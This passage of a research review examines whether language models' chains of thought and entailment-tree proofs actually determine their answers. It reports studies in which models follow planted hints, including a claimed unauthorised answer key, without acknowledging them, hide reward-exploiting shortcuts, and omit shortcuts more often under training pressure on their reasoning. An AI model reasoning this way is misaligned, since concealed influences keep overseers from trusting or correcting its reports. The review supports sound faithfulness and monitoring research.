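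The gain in accuracy, about 22 EntailmentBank questions, doesn't depend on GPT-4's assessment of the trees, and it suggests that the new judges were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, since the new judges had also trained on thousands of steps from TREEWISE's own searches and the ordinary judges hadn't. Human raters who didn't know which judges had chosen each tree could settle whether the proofs improved.

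### Replacing or removing the facts

If a system really reasons from the facts it receives, it should fail when they are the wrong facts. Creswell and Shanahan tested this by giving each system the facts from a different question. A question about congestion at an airport might arrive with facts about plant roots, for example, and no proof from those facts could answer it. They used the easier EntailmentBank test, which normally supplies only the necessary facts, and ran their own system without search. The results, in percent correct, were:

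| System | Right facts | Another question's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate selection and inference | 72.4 | 9.4 |
| Single model that writes a proof, then an answer | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 50.0 | 23.0 |

When given useless facts, the two baselines kept almost half their accuracy, while Creswell and Shanahan's system kept 13%. Creswell and Shanahan attribute the baselines' remaining accuracy to "cheating" or chance. Chance could explain nearly all of it, because most of these questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%. The baselines had to choose an option, but Creswell and Shanahan's system could answer "Unknown".

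The test therefore gives little evidence that the baselines answered from memory. It mainly shows that one system usually declined to answer when it had no proof. Declining is valuable because a lucky guess with an irrelevant proof attached could mislead a user. A fairer comparison would let every system decline, then measure how often each one answered and how often those answers were right.

For ProofWriter's artificial puzzles, Creswell and Shanahan kept the rules and removed the facts. A puzzle might still contain the rule that anyone young and round is kind, but not the facts that Bob is young and round, so a valid proof that Bob is kind would be impossible. Every answer is true or false, so guessing scores 50%:

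| System | Facts and rules | Rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate selection and inference | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Single model that writes a proof, then an answer | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter, trained to add an answer | 53.5 | 53.4 |

This version gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. The single model lost only about four points and stayed well above chance, so the rules must have revealed some of the answers. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the model looked for a rule whose conclusion matched the question. A rule ending in "is kind" makes it more likely that someone in the puzzle is kind.

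EntailmentWriter's accuracy was close to chance with or without the facts. Yet its intermediate conclusions matched the reference proofs more closely than those of Creswell and Shanahan's system, so it could write many of the right conclusions and then fail to use them in answering.

Creswell and Shanahan's system answered "Unknown" 69.7% of the time when the facts were missing. If that figure covers the same questions as its 29.5% accuracy, the system attempted the other 30.3% and got nearly all of them right. Guessing would have got half of them right, so this system must have used hints in the rules too. Its design reduced the use of shortcuts but did not eliminate it.

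Neither test shows that a system uses its proof. A model could read the facts, work out the answer internally and then write a proof that played no part in reaching it. Given the wrong facts, this model would fail just as a system that relied on its proof would. To tell the two apart, researchers have to keep the facts the same and change the reasoning.

### Changing the written reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether early Claude models' answers depended on their chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that its effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. They also replaced the whole chain with rows of dots, a test described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). If the answer stayed the same, it didn't depend on the words in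 the chain. The models are long out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, made the model carry on from a damaged chain. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small 2024 model from Google, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Some alterations changed a number or an operation. Others asserted a wrong answer with confidence, ruled out the right one or reversed a conclusion. The table covers 21,238 of these continuations:

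| Questions | Accuracy before any change (%) | Altered chains that ended in a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (school to professional exams) | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.9 | 40.9 |

Errors carried through to the answer more often when the questions were harder for the model. But the kind of error also varied with difficulty, because the GSM8K alterations changed only numbers and operations, while the others changed claims in words. Jia and Mu therefore also tested errors in words on GSM8K, which carried through in 6.5% of cases, and numerical errors on a harder arithmetic task, which carried through in 64.5%. Difficulty thus mattered far more than the kind of error. A small Llama model showed the same pattern. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed errors less often on all the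 tasks.

The low score for arithmetic can mean either that the model doesn't use its chain of reasoning or that it checks the chain and corrects the planted error, as a good reasoner should. A model that recalculates a wrong number and continues from there is still using the chain, so the low score doesn't establish Jia and Mu's conclusion that on easy tasks the model "ignores its own reasoning".

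Jia and Mu tried to tell these cases apart by having a language model label each recovery as either correcting the error or ignoring it. But the share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded the model's instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on this wording, so it is the more reliable result.

Another approach is to find out when the model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they used three ways to predict the final answer:

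- A probe predicted it from the model's internal activity.
- They interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- A separate language model read the text so far and reported which answer it had committed to, if any.

On MMLU questions, the probe and the interrupted model were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

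They also stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high. This removed up to 80% of the text on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the reasoning on the easier questions therefore made little difference to the models' answers.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", which may be too harsh. A teacher who knows the answer and then sets out the reasons produces the same pattern without pretending to be unsure. The reasoning also wasn't always performative. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in chains where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, although they didn't reliably coincide with those shifts.

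EntailmentBank's questions come from grade-school science exams and are easier than most of MMLU, so a current model asked for both an answer and a tree has probably computed the answer before it writes the first premise. For the tree to determine the answer, the system has to be built that way, as Entailer and the system by Creswell and Shanahan were.

### Planting a hint in the question

Even when the answer depends on the reasoning, the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) treats these two issues as separate lines of research. Tests like those above check whether the reasoning affects the answer, while hint tests check whether the reasoning mentions something in the prompt that affected the answer.

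Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. According to Young, they arranged worked examples so that the right answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues systematically swayed models towards the suggested answers, and the models' explanations never mentioned the cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning chains mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their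 chains mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One claimed that a Stanford professor favoured it, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that someone had obtained it from the answer key without authorisation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Two automatic methods then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Results for five of the models, in percent, were:

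| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | Key phrases, then a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 |

The choice of judge can greatly change a model's rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the left-hand column and first by the right-hand one. The key-phrase method counts any chain containing words such as "the professor believes", even if the chain later dismisses the professor's opinion. Claude instead had to decide whether the chain depended on the hint.

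DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is also nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and partly to possible updates to the model. These rates can show that omissions are common, but they don't measure a fixed property of a model.

The kind of hint also made a large difference. Claude judged that models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's hint 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Young also cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models are least likely to acknowledge a hint when it leads them to the right answer, which is also when users have the least reason to look for one.

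A rough keyword count found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers they then gave to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. An entailment tree resembles the answer more than the reasoning because it is a tidy argument written for a reader, with no natural place to mention a hint such as "a professor suggested this".

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

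Zaman and Srivastava think that hint tests are too harsh. They tested three small models on OpenBookQA and two other question sets. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots. This changed the answer in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. A chain can therefore influence an answer without mentioning the hint.

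The researchers also trained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half the chains they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. The methods often gave different results. Gemma did relatively well on the test that replaced the chain with dots but poorly on the forgetting test, where the smaller Llama did well.

Suppose a prompt includes a hint that a professor favours "the paper plate" as the thing a magnet will stick to. The model might write that paper plates often have a metallic coating and that magnets stick to metal, then choose the plate because of that argument. The hint would then have influenced the answer through the argument. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to separate the part of the hint's influence that passes through the reasoning chain from the part that reaches the answer directly. They found that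 some of the influence passed through chains that never mentioned the hint.

Their argument that such chains are merely incomplete also relies on a measure called faithful@*k*. Suppose a model writes *n* chains for a question and *c* of them mention the hint. The measure is the probability that a random selection of *k* chains includes at least one that mentions it:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

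Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For hints from a professor, one model scored close to 0.9 at *k* = 16, and the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

This is weaker support than it looks, because faithful@16 is already 0.91 if only 13 of 100 chains mention the hint. The measure shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally sees one chain, which in this example would leave it out 87% of the time.

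Part of the dispute is over what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava distinguish an incomplete explanation from an unfaithful one, whereas Barez and colleagues count completeness among the requirements of faithfulness. They disagree less about the facts, since Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain is faithful. But Zaman and Srivastava's results do refute the stronger claim that a chain that doesn't mention a hint must have been irrelevant to the answer.

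A system can satisfy a strict causal definition of faithfulness and still give reasoning that doesn't reveal the influence of a hint. *CASE* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the chain. Its method discourages the model from attending to the prompt when it answers. But the model had access to the prompt when it computed its internal states for the chain, so those states can carry information that isn't in the words. Creswell and Shanahan's design is stricter, because the model that picks an option receives only the text of the last conclusion. But the model that selects facts still receives the question, so a professor's opinion in the question could affect which facts it chooses without this showing in the finished proof.

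Training that targets the written reasoning can make omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning raised the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention from 11.2% to 36.4%. Rewarding a model for proofs that satisfy a judge might have a similar effect, improving the proofs without changing how the model reaches its answers.

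### Can a proof justify an answer it didn't produce?

Arguably, it doesn't matter whether the answer depends on the proof, as long as the proof is good. If the leaves are true and the steps are valid, the answer is well supported, however the system arrived at it. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before they can prove it, and this doesn't count against the proof. The annotators who wrote EntailmentBank's trees also knew the answers in advance.

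A program that checks formal mathematics should never accept a proof of a false statement, so its approval shows that the statement is true. When a proof is in ordinary English, approval is only evidence that the answer is right, and its strength depends on how often the same check would approve a proof of a wrong answer.

Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and a reader approves 90% of its proofs of right answers. If the reader also approves 60% of its proofs of wrong answers, the chance that an approved answer is right is

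(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60) = 0.82

If the reader approves only 10% of the proofs of wrong answers, the probability that an approved proof's answer is right is 0.96. These numbers are invented, but real checks also vary in how strongly a pass supports the answer. A pass from VeriCoT was strong evidence of a right answer on ProofWriter's puzzles but very weak evidence on biomedical questions.

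When a system chooses its answer first and then looks for support, it is harder to judge whether the answer depends on the proof, because the reader never sees how well the system could have supported another option. Entailer's proof that plants are the source of tomatoes relies on tomatoes being food. The same proof works for turkeys, but this weakness is easy to miss when only the tomato proof is shown. Showing the best proof for each option would expose it, and readers could compare the proofs without knowing how the system chose its answer.

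A proof can justify an answer it didn't produce if the reader can check the proof and wrong answers rarely come with proofs that pass. But the reader can't use such a proof to predict what the system will do next. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* distinguishes reasoning that is sufficient (it could determine the answer) from reasoning that is necessary (changing it would change the answer). A model that defers to professors could write a sufficient proof every time a professor was right. An auditor who read only those proofs would not expect the model to fail when a professor was wrong.

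The difference also matters to anyone who wants to correct the system. When a user tells Entailer that copper isn't magnetic, the proof that a magnet attracts a penny no longer holds, and the answer can change. A model that had answered directly could accept the correction, write a new proof that doesn't mention copper and still give the same wrong answer. The same could happen in Entailer's combined mode when the answer comes from the model's direct judgement rather than from the best proof.
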